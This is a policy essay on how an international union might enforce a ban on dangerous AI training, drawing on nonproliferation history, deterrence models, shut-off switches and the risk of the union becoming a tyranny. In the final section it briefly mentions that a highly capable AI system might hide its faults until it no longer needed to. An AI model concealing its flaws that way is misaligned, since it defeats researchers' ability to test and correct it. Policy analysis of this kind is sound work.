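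The nuclear-armed outsider would also know that the union's members disagreed. In the table's second row, a 60% chance of detection and a 60% chance that action succeeds deter the outsider only if it believes the union is at least 93% likely to act. Few governments would be that sure an alliance would attack a nuclear power.

### Fighting again after a major war

A recent war could weaken that belief further. In May 1945, at Winston Churchill's request, British military planners studied a surprise attack on Soviet forces in Europe. They warned that it would probably lead to a long total war with heavy losses, and Churchill dropped the idea. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947, and soldiers overseas protested that they were not going home fast enough.

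Britain had faced a similar problem after the First World War. In September 1922 Turkish nationalist troops, who rejected the peace treaty the Allies had imposed on the Ottoman Empire, approached a small British force at Chanak, near the Dardanelles. Britain threatened war. France and Italy withdrew their troops, Canada declined to send any without a vote in its parliament, and much of the British public opposed fighting. The British government fell within weeks, and in 1923 the Allies accepted a new treaty much more favorable to Turkey.

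Yet exhausted countries do fight again. The United States went to war in Korea five years after the Second World War ended. Jack Levy and Clifton Morgan (1986) tested for war-weariness in the great powers' wars since about 1500 and found little evidence that one war makes a state less likely to fight another soon afterwards. But their data cover many kinds of war, and a war to enforce a treaty against a country that has not attacked anyone may be harder to justify to a tired public.

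War can also make governments more willing to use force. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. At the end of a war, the union's members would have forces in place, recent intelligence and commanders used to taking risks, so outsiders might find their threats most believable in the first months of peace. The union could use those months to secure the largest undeclared clusters before its armies went home. Later it could keep small specialised units for cyber operations and air strikes, which voters would notice less than an invasion. Those units could damage a data centre, but if the target fought back, the members would still have to decide whether to send an army.

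## Small groups and the falling cost of dangerous AI

Sanctions and air strikes threaten things governments value, such as trade, territory and staying in power. A sect or criminal network may have none of these to lose. In the deterrence model, its P is little more than its members' fear of prison, so it will probably go ahead unless it expects to fail. A sect that looks forward to the end of the world might not count a catastrophe as a loss. The union would have to find such groups and physically stop them, but the police who could do that answer to whichever government controls the territory.

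### Making every government police its own territory

The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments must refuse such actors any support, and must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, transporting or financing these weapons. They must also account for and guard related materials, and control their borders and exports.

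The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties bind every UN member, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI would legally require states that had rejected the union's treaty to police private developers. The permanent members might well allow it, because governments that want a weapon for themselves rarely want private groups to have it, and Resolution 1540 did not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals.

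The resolution does not authorise force, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out, so it depends on a monitoring committee and on governments willing to help. Implementation has been slow. Governments were supposed to report within six months on what they had done, but nearly 22 years later eight of the 193 had not. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the committee had only six of its nine experts in March 2026, and Russia and the United States disagreed about how closely it should supervise them. *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that the committee has published its first technical guide to export controls.

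A government can also report without being able to enforce anything. A United Nations summary of a Council meeting in August 2025 mentions 33 requests for assistance from 24 countries. An AI union would probably achieve more by training customs officers and prosecutors in such countries than by threatening their governments.

AI work is also easier to divide among countries than weapons work. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for its part, but only if all three have joined.

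### Stopping shipments

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the North Korean ship *So San* on its way to Yemen and found 15 Scud-type missiles. Spain and the United States had no legal basis for seizing them, so they let the ship go. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes this as one reason the United States and ten other countries started the PSI the following year. Participants share intelligence, practise searches together and review their own laws so that officials can seize suspicious cargo when it reaches a port.

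The Proliferation Security Initiative has no secretariat and is not binding. Its *Statement of Interdiction Principles* asks governments only to "seriously consider" letting others search ships that fly their flag. The United States has therefore signed separate boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest shipping registries. The agreements typically give the ship's flag country two hours to refuse a search.

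The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes 116 states, but not China, India, Pakistan or Russia. The initiative also exempts government transport. A Pakistani military aircraft reportedly collected missiles in North Korea in 2002, and the initiative's members could not legally have stopped it. American officials credited the initiative with helping to stop more than 30 shipments by mid-2006, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether those shipments would have been stopped without it. When the United States tried to put the word "interdict" into Resolution 1540, China had it removed.

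A union could use similar arrangements to intercept smuggled chips, but a trained model doesn't have to travel by ship. The trillion-parameter model from the opening example takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sending the file over a one-gigabit internet connection, which many homes have, would take about four and a half hours.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's network began selling Pakistan's centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987, and nobody broke it up until 2003. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* calls the network a hybrid because it combined Pakistan's state nuclear programme with private suppliers. Operatives in at least a dozen countries made, sold or moved parts, and Libya paid $100 million, according to American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discusses Depth of Khan's Nuclear Network* (2004). The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*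 says Khan's laboratory reportedly printed colour brochures and offered customers technical help around the clock.

The network did lasting damage. Albright and Hinderstein think that without it, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Laufer (2005), who compiled a chronology of the sales, warned that their full extent was unknown.

Experts had suspected Khan for years. American and British intelligence officers eventually followed the network's members, recorded their conversations and penetrated its operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. In October 2003 the United States asked a German company to divert its ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed one container, which reached Libya the following March. Some American officials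 credited the Proliferation Security Initiative with the seizure, while others said it was part of a separate operation. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, but the government kept him under house arrest.

The intelligence agencies had time to watch the network and learn who belonged to it, because customers needed years to turn parts into a working plant. An AI union would have much less time. If it delayed stopping a group with a thousand chips so it could identify the group's suppliers, the group could finish a forbidden run in about 12 days.

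The Khan network may also not have been fully private. Many diplomats and specialists told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the scientists could not have acted without senior military officers knowing. If they were right, the network is better evidence of what officials can sell while their government denies it than of what a group can do alone. Pakistan, which the United States again needed as an ally, faced no serious punishment.

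Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinner family, Khan's associates in Switzerland. The government destroyed the files in 2007, but it could not know whether anyone else had a copy.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could build

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is the best-known example of a private group that tried to build weapons of mass destruction without government help. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. By 1995 the sect had around 10,000 followers in Japan and probably more than that in Russia, and some members had degrees in chemistry, physics and medicine. Some estimates put its assets at the time as high as $1 billion.

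Aum's biological weapons program failed. The group tried to produce botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo without making anyone seriously ill. Genetic tests later showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain from an animal vaccine. Aum also looked for uranium on a sheep station it bought in Western Australia, but it never came close to a nuclear weapon.

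The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It built a plant near Mount Fuji that was supposed to produce tens of tonnes of sarin. The plant never worked properly, but members made smaller amounts in a laboratory and used some of it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

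The police could have stopped Aum earlier. Neighbours complained of fumes in 1994, and investigators found traces of sarin near the plant that year. But the police were reluctant to act against a registered religion, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995. Resolution 1540 now requires governments to have such laws.

A group like Aum could afford the hardware for a forbidden AI project. Aum is often said to have spent about $30 million on its sarin programme, which would buy nearly a thousand H100s at 2025 prices. Skilled people would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but they cite David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon and estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget.

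Aum's failures are only partly reassuring. Aum struggled because it had to repeat difficult laboratory work in secret, with members chosen for loyalty as well as skill. A group that tried to invent a better AI system would have similar trouble. But a copy of someone else's model works as well as the original, so a sect with mediocre engineers could run a system that it lacked the skill to build.

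### How fast the needed computation falls

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured it using more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency multiplied by between about 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Later estimates by researchers at Epoch AI and MIRI are higher, and very uncertain.

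If the needed computation falls by a factor of g each year, it has fallen by gᵗ after t years. Setting gᵗ equal to 100 gives the time until it has fallen a hundredfold:

t = ln 100 / ln g

Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban begins. If that requirement falls a hundredfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips can do the computation in about 12 days. A second hundredfold drop brings it to 10²² FLOP, which takes a week on 16 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered.

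| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Invented, for a research ban that works well | 25 | 51 |
| 1.8 | Slow end of the range in Ho and colleagues | 7.8 | 16 |
| 3 | Their central estimate, rounded | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 5.3 | Fast end of their range | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Illustration of a higher estimate | 2.6 | 5.1 |

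A union could respond by lowering its limits every year, but it could not do so for long. With a threefold gain each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about one chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The past rate of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to what small groups could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gain came from a few big changes. At 2023 levels of computation, 72% of it (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from balancing model size and training data better. The gains were also much smaller in small training runs,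 perhaps only a factor of 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

This should somewhat reassure a union, because it suggests that some methods would help a company with a huge data centre more than a sect with a few chips. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a millionth of what 16 chips can do in a week, so the finding may not apply to the groups that matter. Progress in jumps is also harder to prepare for than a steady threefold gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If someone made a similar discovery in secret, the union would not know that its limits were too high.

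### Restricting research

The table shows why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computation, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Lowering g from 3 to 1.2 would delay the first hundredfold fall by about 21 years. No plausible improvement in inspections would gain as much time. They also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need far less computation, in which case limits on training runs would offer little protection.

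One objection is that nobody can define the forbidden research well. For example, the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so an official applying the draft's exemption for particular applications would probably have approved their work.

New methods are also hard to police, because one can be just a few pages of mathematics or code. Until 1996, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters published the code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed text.

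Biologists have been more cooperative. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Scientists largely complied. But the pause lasted only months, the guidelines let most of the work resume, and public funders could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. An AI ban might have to last decades, and some of the people it restricts could earn millions by breaking it.

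A partial ban could still be useful. If researchers cannot legally publish, raise money or hire for this work, most will work on something else, and the rest will be unable to build on one another's results. Limits on computation should also help, because some improvements show up only in large runs, which researchers without large clusters cannot do, so they may never find them. But if AI systems themselves become good at AI research, a small group could make progress without recruiting experts.

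The ban would do some harm even if it worked. It would hold back more efficient methods, which make useful AI cheaper, especially for poorer countries, and universities would have to ask officials which ideas they may study. People who think the danger is small will reasonably see this as censorship. Those who accept the danger but dislike the ban would have to explain what the union should do once 16 chips are enough to build dangerous AI.

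### Models that anyone can download

Neither kind of restriction affects models that developers have already released. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' files. In 2026 the best of these models are highly capable, though they trail the leading closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much computation to train as the MIRI draft would allow, can run on a single H100. Supporters of open release argue that it lets independent researchers find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the open release of much more capable models could help malicious people develop biological weapons.

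A union could order websites to remove the files and punish companies that released new ones, but copies would survive on private drives, and their owners could modify them. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, which 16 unregistered chips could complete in about ten weeks. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation. The union could therefore control only future releases, and the later it started, the more capable the models already in private hands would be.

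Small groups could also train a model together. Newer methods do not need very fast links between sites, because each site trains its own copy for many steps and only occasionally combines its changes with the others'. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the draft's limit. Public projects of this kind have since grown, but none is known to have matched the leading companies' largest runs.

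A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, even if slow connections halved their speed. This would be illegal under the draft, but no single site would look suspicious. If each of 100 operators had a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 63% over a year but only about 4% over those two weeks. The union's best opportunity to catch the group would be while it was still recruiting and buying chips.

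### Would weak states become havens?

A country whose government has collapsed may be a poor base for a group that wants to avoid the police. Al-Qaeda members who went to Somalia in the early 1990s complained of quarrelling clans, high costs and unreliable partners, according to captured letters that the US military academy at West Point published in 2007. Khan's network mostly used countries with good ports, banks and workshops. A functioning economy with inattentive officials was more useful for its work than a collapsed state. Near Johannesburg, one South African company spent three years building the network a 200-ton processing system worth about $33 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

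An armed group that controls a city can sometimes have both. Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, took over the city's university laboratories and produced mustard gas, until air strikes and the arrest of key specialists disrupted the work.

AI needs less infrastructure than a nuclear programme. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about a megawatt with cooling. Diesel generators could supply that for 12 days with roughly 80,000 litres of fuel, which would fill about three tanker lorries. Sixteen chips could run on one small generator. The group's engineers could operate the chips from abroad. But a remote site would need a reliable internet connection, spare parts and protection from whoever controlled the road, and the chips would be safer from thieves in an ordinary office building in a large city.

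The most dangerous place after a major war might be an advanced country whose government had lost control, because it would have chips, unemployed engineers and weak police. Russia in the early 1990s was somewhat like this. The cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited thousands of followers there, bought a military helicopter and tried to obtain nuclear weapons. Western governments and Japan were more worried about hostile states hiring Soviet weapons scientists, and in 1994 they and Russia opened a centre in Moscow to pay those scientists for civilian research. A union of states could do the same for AI engineers, but would have to start within weeks of the ceasefire.

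If a local government could not stop a forbidden project, the union might want to act on that government's territory. The United States claimed a right to do this in 2014, when it bombed Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It argued that Syria was unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Many governments reject that argument, but a weak government might agree to a joint police raid, especially if the union had already been training and paying its police.

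## Whether the union holds together and who restrains it

The members that carry out police raids, embargoes and air strikes bear the burden, while every member benefits. If too many members leave the work to others, the union breaks up. But a union strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere might also be too strong for anyone to restrain or dissolve.

### Why members leave enforcement to others

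Suppose a union has twenty members. Each one that joins an embargo loses 3 and raises the chance of stopping a forbidden project by five percentage points. Stopping the project is worth 40 to every member. A member that joins therefore gains 2 (5% of 40) but loses 3, so it would rather stay out, whatever the others do. Yet if all twenty joined, each would come out 37 ahead (40 minus 3). A member that valued success at 80 would gain 4 and join even alone, which helps explain why the largest country in an alliance usually does more than its share. The League of Nations had much the same problem when it imposed sanctions on Italy.

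Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. Under the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises had committed an act of war against all the others, and they had to break off trade with it at once. About fifty governments agreed within days that Italy had broken the Covenant. From 18 November they stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms and some materials, such as rubber and tin. But they kept selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

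Most governments had a reason to avoid doing more. Yugoslavia had already lost one of its main export markets. Britain expected to do most of the fighting if Mussolini answered an oil embargo with war, and wanted to keep its fleet intact in case of trouble with Japan. France hoped for Italian help against Germany. The United States was outside the League, and its companies were selling Italy more oil than before, so members could argue that an embargo would only lose them sales to the Americans. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Mussolini much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked and the British minister resigned, but the League never imposed the oil embargo. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League gave up its sanctions in July.

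Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini may have been exaggerating, but governments had chosen sanctions they could afford rather than the complete break in trade that the League of Nations Covenant required. An AI union would be tempted to avoid a full embargo on chips, because the few members that make them would bear most of the lost sales. It could collect a levy from every member in years without an embargo and use the money to compensate the chip-making members during one.

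### How much a treaty can demand

Scholars of the managerial school, led by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, would call Italy an unrepresentative case. They argue that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and that breaches usually result from vague wording or a government's lack of means, so advice, money and openness work better than punishment. They also warn that punishing a minor breach can start a long series of retaliations and alienate a partner the punisher may need later.

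Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt the explanation. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties require members to depart only modestly from what they would have done anyway. They compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it plays easier music.

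Downs and his co-authors call the change that a treaty requires its "depth", and argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. In their example, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheater expects to lose the deal for two periods. Even the threat of losing the deal forever supports a cut of only about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

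The ban on large training runs would require little change from most countries, which were never going to attempt one, but an extremely large change from the United States and China. Compliance by 190 other members might therefore be little evidence that the union could hold the two most important countries to the ban.

Punishment is also harder to rely on with AI than with tariffs, because there may be no later chance to punish the cheater. Suppose a deal is worth 1 a year to a government that values each year at 95% of the one before. Losing the deal forever would be a penalty of 19, which outweighs any smaller gain from cheating. If there is an even chance that the cheater builds a superintelligence it can control, and nobody can punish it afterwards, the expected penalty falls to 9.5. The union would have to rely more on catching the project early than on threatening to punish it later.

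A long-lasting agreement can also be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then have to enforce them in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if neither cheats. Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more readily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes enforcement easier, but shows that it can also make states bargain harder and delay agreement, because they will be bound by the terms for longer.

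For example, suppose a government could win terms worth an extra 2 a year by holding out, but loses 8 for each year without a deal. If it expects the deal to last three years, the better terms are worth 6 in total, less than it would lose in one year of delay. If it expects the deal to last thirty years, they are worth 60, and it might hold out for up to seven years. (This ignores any preference for earlier benefits.) Two rivals negotiating a permanent AI ban would have the same reason to hold out for better terms on how many chips each may keep and who inspects whom. A temporary agreement would be easier to sign, but each side would have less reason to comply as the end approached.

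### The right to leave

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration but allows withdrawal. Under Article XV, a member may leave on the same grounds as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, it must either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment in custody approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors must certify that it will be unable to build or run a forbidden system. After it leaves, other members may still use sabotage or force against it if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

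According to the draft, these exit conditions appear to be stricter than any in earlier treaties. They are meant to stop a government from leaving and keeping the technology it acquired as a member, as North Korea did. A government that gave notice and then refused to surrender its chips would be in open breach, so other members would not have to prove what it planned to do with the chips.

But notice periods also give a departing state time to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its designers spent those two years planning the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built, while the limits still applied. A one-year notice period would be long enough for four consecutive ninety-day training runs, so the union would need to seal the departing state's largest computing clusters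 within days of receiving notice.

The clause requiring departing countries to give up their chips is likely to work best against those whose departure matters least. If the United States or China refused, the other members would have to attack a nuclear power or let it keep its chips, and the departing government would presumably keep its seat on the council throughout its notice period. A small country that left because the two great powers were abusing their position would still have to give up chips that its companies and hospitals used legally. Some governments might reasonably refuse to join on those terms.

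Unlimited duration also does little by itself to keep a treaty in force. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date either, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

### Shut-off devices held by a rival

The notes to the MIRI draft suggest ways to make leaving less useful. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that permanently disable the chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

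These devices are central to a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. The proposal aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Plan A would ban rapid, automated self-improvement but let companies keep building data centres and selling AI. If the deal collapsed after several years, the rivals would have far more chips than when they stopped racing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests that rivals hold the switches, or that the United States build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's sites without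 killing anyone.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the switches failed. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If inspectors needed several days to confirm a breach, they might be too late. The cheater could also copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them.

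Even a government that could destroy the cheater's computers in time might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation. China would also expect to lose its own data centres if it disabled American ones, but under Plan A it is supposed to disable them anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose that losing its data centres would do China 5 units of harm and a catastrophe would do it 100. It should disable the American data centres only if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. Once AI runs much of the economy, the harm from losing its data centres might be 40 units, and the required reduction would rise to more than 40 points. The threat would therefore become less believable as AI became more useful.

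Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

A rival could also misuse the switches. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country less dependent on AI chips might gain by disabling everyone's, and that an unstable leader might do it on impulse. Experts might disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can confirm that missiles are in the air. The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before someone uses a switch. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be safer than the present race, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone designed one. The MIRI draft already has such a procedure, though either great power can block it.

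A union with a strict ban would face less danger from a sudden collapse if it also limited the number of chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because it would stop people from using today's AI systems. A cap on new chips would be a compromise, and unlike a switch, it would still work if both governments became too afraid to act.

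The way the war ended would affect who accepted such devices. A victor could impose switches on a defeated country without accepting any itself, but the switches would then be a means of control, and the defeated government would have a strong reason to remove them. Two undefeated rivals would need equal switches, and each would be trusting a recent enemy with part of its economy. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he envisions to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. Their alliance worked against Germany despite mutual distrust and spying, but it broke up within a few years of victory. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

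### Could the union become a tyranny?

The American economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could make tyranny permanent. Earlier totalitarian regimes fell or softened. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks freer, richer countries did much to undermine such regimes, because rulers and subjects could see that another system worked better. Under a worldwide tyranny there would be no such countries, and better surveillance would help the government detect opponents. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25% if only one country remained.

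Opponents of strict chip controls think they would be dangerous even without a world state. Governments can control uranium without watching the people who use electricity from nuclear power stations. But AI chips do many kinds of work, and inspectors may be unable to identify the dangerous kind without seeing much of the rest. Whoever ran the controls would have power over an important resource and access to other people's secrets. Opponents argue that draconian controls could therefore produce a permanent dictatorship, which might be worse than the catastrophe the controls were meant to prevent. They consider it especially reckless to build such controls while democracy is already in retreat.

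Plan A would guarantee privacy for only a small share of AI use, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The plan would guarantee that operators keep no records of public use on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee, making the protected share one in a million. A commenter on the essay argues that the people carrying out any plan governments adopt would prefer a version that gives them more power, so they would drop the privacy rules first. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use.

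Supporters of a ban reply that an AI race would concentrate power more than a ban would. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs, and that governments would then have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer needed.

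This reply is convincing if superintelligence arrives suddenly and its owner can control it. If nobody can control it, the race leads to a disaster rather than a dictatorship, which is a different argument for a ban. If progress is gradual and competitors catch up, a race might spread the technology widely, in which case the union would concentrate power more than the race would.

Caplan's argument also depends on how closely the union resembles a single world government. A union of separate states with their own armies is far from one, and people could still compare the countries inside it. The federation with its own police and soldiers comes much closer. The more immediate danger is that member governments would use chip registers and lists of researchers against their own citizens, with the union's approval as an excuse. But a ban would also deny those governments the AI systems most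 useful to a tyrant.

Whether the union is safer than an AI race depends largely on how long the union lasts. Suppose a race would have a 10% chance of producing a lasting tyranny, and the union a 0.3% chance each year. The union's total risk is about 3% after ten years and about 14% after fifty. On these invented figures, the union is the safer choice for about 35 years, or less if the race would resume when the union ended.

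### An exception for the union's own AI

The union might be tempted to build the systems it forbids. Its inspectors would want better AI to search satellite images, its generals would worry about a secret project abroad, and its safety researchers would want more capable models to study. All of them could be sincere, but an exempt programme would face no competitor, and the union could legally stop anyone else from catching up.

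Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The board would decide what the project's AI systems were for and whom they obeyed. If those systems quickly improved themselves, the project could automate most of the economy, raise an army of machines and disarm other states. According to the note, this is speculative and depends on how fast, large and concentrated the improvement is. A private company is less likely to get that far, in the note's assessment, because its own government could step in. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone would be left to restrain a union that already included the strongest governments.

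If governments build AGI together, Forethought tentatively prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by a single government. It would fix each country's voting weight in advance, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its votes. Forethought would also give countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, since a country that feared domination might steal the model or attack the project. A union that had spent years bombing unlicensed data centres would struggle to make those promises credible.

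It would be safer to apply the training limits to the union's own staff and give the inspectors no AI laboratory. Any project exempted from these rules should need the consent of members with no part in it, and those members should control its shut-off switch.

### Limits on the union's powers

Several arrangements could restrain the union, but most of them also make it slower or easier to break up. For example, its powers could be divided so that one body looks for violations, another judges the evidence, and national governments carry out the penalties. Kokotajlo would have no global regulator, and would let each country regulate its own companies while other countries checked the results. Either arrangement makes it harder for one group to seize control, but also gives a cheater more chances to find an ally. Both can also delay enforcement, which is acceptable for sanctions that can wait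 a few months, but less so for stopping a training run that will finish in days.

A narrow mandate would be less intrusive. The union could have authority over large clusters and a published list of research subjects, but no right to collect the contents of ordinary users' conversations. Courts in each member country could throw out evidence that inspectors gathered for any other purpose. Narrow mandates tend to widen, however. If better methods made smaller clusters dangerous, the union would have a good reason to inspect universities and then homes. It should therefore need a new treaty, ratified by national parliaments, before extending its authority to clusters below a certain size.

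The MIRI draft includes a review conference of all members every three years, but only the Executive Council can change the treaty, and it must do so by consensus. The Council must consider other members' recommendations but can reject them. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. The same rule would let either great power keep an abusive provision in force, so a large majority of the other members should at least be able to suspend the union's more intrusive powers.

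Expiry dates are a stronger check, because the union has to win support again to continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, partly because several countries without nuclear weapons would not accept permanent inequality. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers renewed their promises on disarmament and a test ban. Many governments without nuclear weapons have since complained that by agreeing they gave up their best means of pressing for disarmament.

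If the whole AI ban expired on a known date, developers would stockpile chips and prepare to race as soon as it ended. The union could instead keep the ban permanent and let specific powers, such as the right to use force or to interview researchers, lapse every five years unless most members voted to renew them. A cheater that wanted to block the renewal would have to persuade a majority rather than just use a veto. Forethought prefers an interim arrangement followed by a new negotiation, as Intelsat had. This would also ease Fearon's problem, since no government would be bargaining over terms it had to accept forever.

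### When the ban should end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that before lifting it, governments might require the field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to have a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would also have to agree that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and the world would need strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

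Researchers may struggle to produce this evidence under a ban. They can test methods on permitted models, but a method that works on those might fail on a much more capable system. Kokotajlo warns that such a system might also hide its faults until it no longer needed to. He doubts that human researchers working alone would finish even in a decade, so he would let AI as good as top human experts help them. Scher and colleagues consider relying on such help too risky. A union would have to choose between a longer ban and more dangerous research.

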